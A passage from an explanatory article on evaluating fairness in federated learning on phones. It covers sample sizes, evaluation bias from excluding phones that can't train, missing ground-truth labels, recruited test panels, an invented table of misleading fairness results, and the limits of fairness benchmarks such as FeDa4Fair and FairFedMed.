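These numbers are right only if the predictions are independent, and predictions for a hundred words typed by one person aren't. If each person supplies m predictions and the correlation between them is r, the number of predictions must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 predictions per person and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is about 6, so the 12,500 predictions become about 74,000, from roughly 740 people.

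The choice of measure also affects how many people the operator has to test. The EOD is calculated only from people who need a heart check. If that is one person in ten, the operator has to test ten times as many people to measure the EOD as precisely as a gap in accuracy.

Testing more people doesn't remove the need to repeat training. Testing a million users would measure the difference between two particular models very precisely, but the next two training runs could still produce a different result.

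### Reaching people whose phones can't train

If the operator tests the model only on phones that are eligible to train it, the test excludes the same people as training did. Taik and colleagues use the term "evaluation bias" for a mismatch between the conditions of a test and those in which people will use the model.

Apple's system has this problem. It was originally built to evaluate and tune models rather than train them, but Paulik and colleagues explain that evaluation tasks are subject to the same opt-in, charging and network conditions as training.

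In the earlier example of an app with a million users, 90,000 of the 300,000 older phones were available for training at least once. Suppose the model's accuracy is 78% on those phones, 70% on the other 210,000 older ones and 80% on all newer phones. A test on available phones would measure a gap of 2 points between older and newer phones, while the gap across everyone the app serves is 7.6 points. Suppose a new selection rule then raises accuracy to 80% on the available older phones and changes nothing else. The test would no longer measure a gap, but the real gap would still be 7 points.

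Evaluation can reach more phones than training because it only requires running the model, while training also requires memory to calculate changes to it. If the finished model will run on people's phones, those phones must be able to run it anyway. To include more of them, the operator could drop the charging requirement, test a few examples at a time and send the candidate models in an ordinary app update. Each phone would return only its number of predictions and how many were correct, which the server could total by group using secure aggregation.

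Evaluation also requires correct answers, which phones may not have. Paulik and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, where measuring errors requires an accurate transcript, but users' corrections cover only the mistakes they notice and fix. Apple therefore used the recogniser's confidence in each word instead. That could make comparisons between groups misleading, because a recogniser with high confidence in wrong transcriptions of an accent would appear to work well for people who have it.

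A recruited panel can solve several of these problems. The operator would invite people from every group, including owners of phones that can't train the model. It would pay them for their time and mobile data and ask for the demographic information the test needs. Panel members could read known sentences aloud, so the right answers wouldn't depend on the model. Volunteers may still differ from people who decline, so the operator should compare the panel with all its users by device type and region.

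As a final check, the operator can run a live A/B test and break down the results by group.

### Results that look better than they are

The table shows invented results for three selection rules. All of them double the smaller group's share of updates, and two of them halve the gap:

| Selection | Smaller group's share of updates | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
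| Uniform | 10% | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| Rule 1 | 20% | 84% | 76% | 8 points |
| Rule 2 | 20% | 79% | 75% | 4 points |
| Rule 3 | 20% | 83% | 79% | 4 points |

Rule 1 improves participation without improving the model for anyone. An operator that reports only the share of updates could present this as a success. Rule 2 narrows the gap by making the model worse for both groups, and worst-group accuracy falls from 76% to 75%. Only Rule 3 improves the model for the smaller group, though it makes it slightly worse for the larger one. A plan written in advance can exclude results like Rule 2's by requiring both a narrower gap and higher accuracy for the worst-served group.

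This problem is more extreme for measures based on positive predictions. Corbucci and colleagues point out that a model guessing at random has almost no demographic disparity, because its guesses don't depend on anyone's group. A small SPD therefore means little unless the operator also reports accuracy.

### What benchmarks can and can't replace

A team without access to phones has to use public data. Heilmann and colleagues write in *FeDa4Fair* that the field has no standard datasets and no agreed way of dividing data among clients. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the 121 papers they reviewed tested fairness methods on data from the relevant domain. Only one of the group fairness papers they reviewed changed client selection.

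FeDa4Fair offers twelve datasets based on US income records, the Dutch census and photos of celebrities. In some, half the clients are biased by one attribute, such as sex, and half by another, such as race. In others, clients are biased against different groups within one attribute. Heilmann and colleagues removed records and, in some datasets, changed labels to create or strengthen these biases. They warn that the altered data no longer represent the real populations. The datasets are therefore useful for testing whether a method can fail, but not for predicting how much it would help real users.

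Half of the datasets are meant to represent devices, but their clients aren't much like phones. For one dataset, Heilmann and colleagues divided each state's income records into six parts and kept the parts with a large enough gap, which left 111 clients. Each client holds many people's records and, unlike a phone, can calculate its own SPD. The census records also don't include charging times, memory limits or missed deadlines. A rule that works on these clients could fail on phones because it needs information that phones don't have, or because the phones it selects are unavailable.

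Adding realistic phone behaviour to such data solves only part of the problem. If a simulation assigns device tiers or charging logs to people at random, as the study of 136,000 phones did, a selection rule has no gap to close and may look unnecessary. The team should link devices to data as they are linked among its own users. If it doesn't know how strong that link is, it should repeat the simulation with weaker and stronger links.

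Benchmarks based on organisations are more suitable when the clients are organisations. *FairFedMed* (2025) provides one for medical imaging and distinguishes equal performance across hospitals from equal performance across demographic groups, such as Asian, Black and White patients. A hospital network could use it to test a selection rule before trying the rule on its own patients' data.
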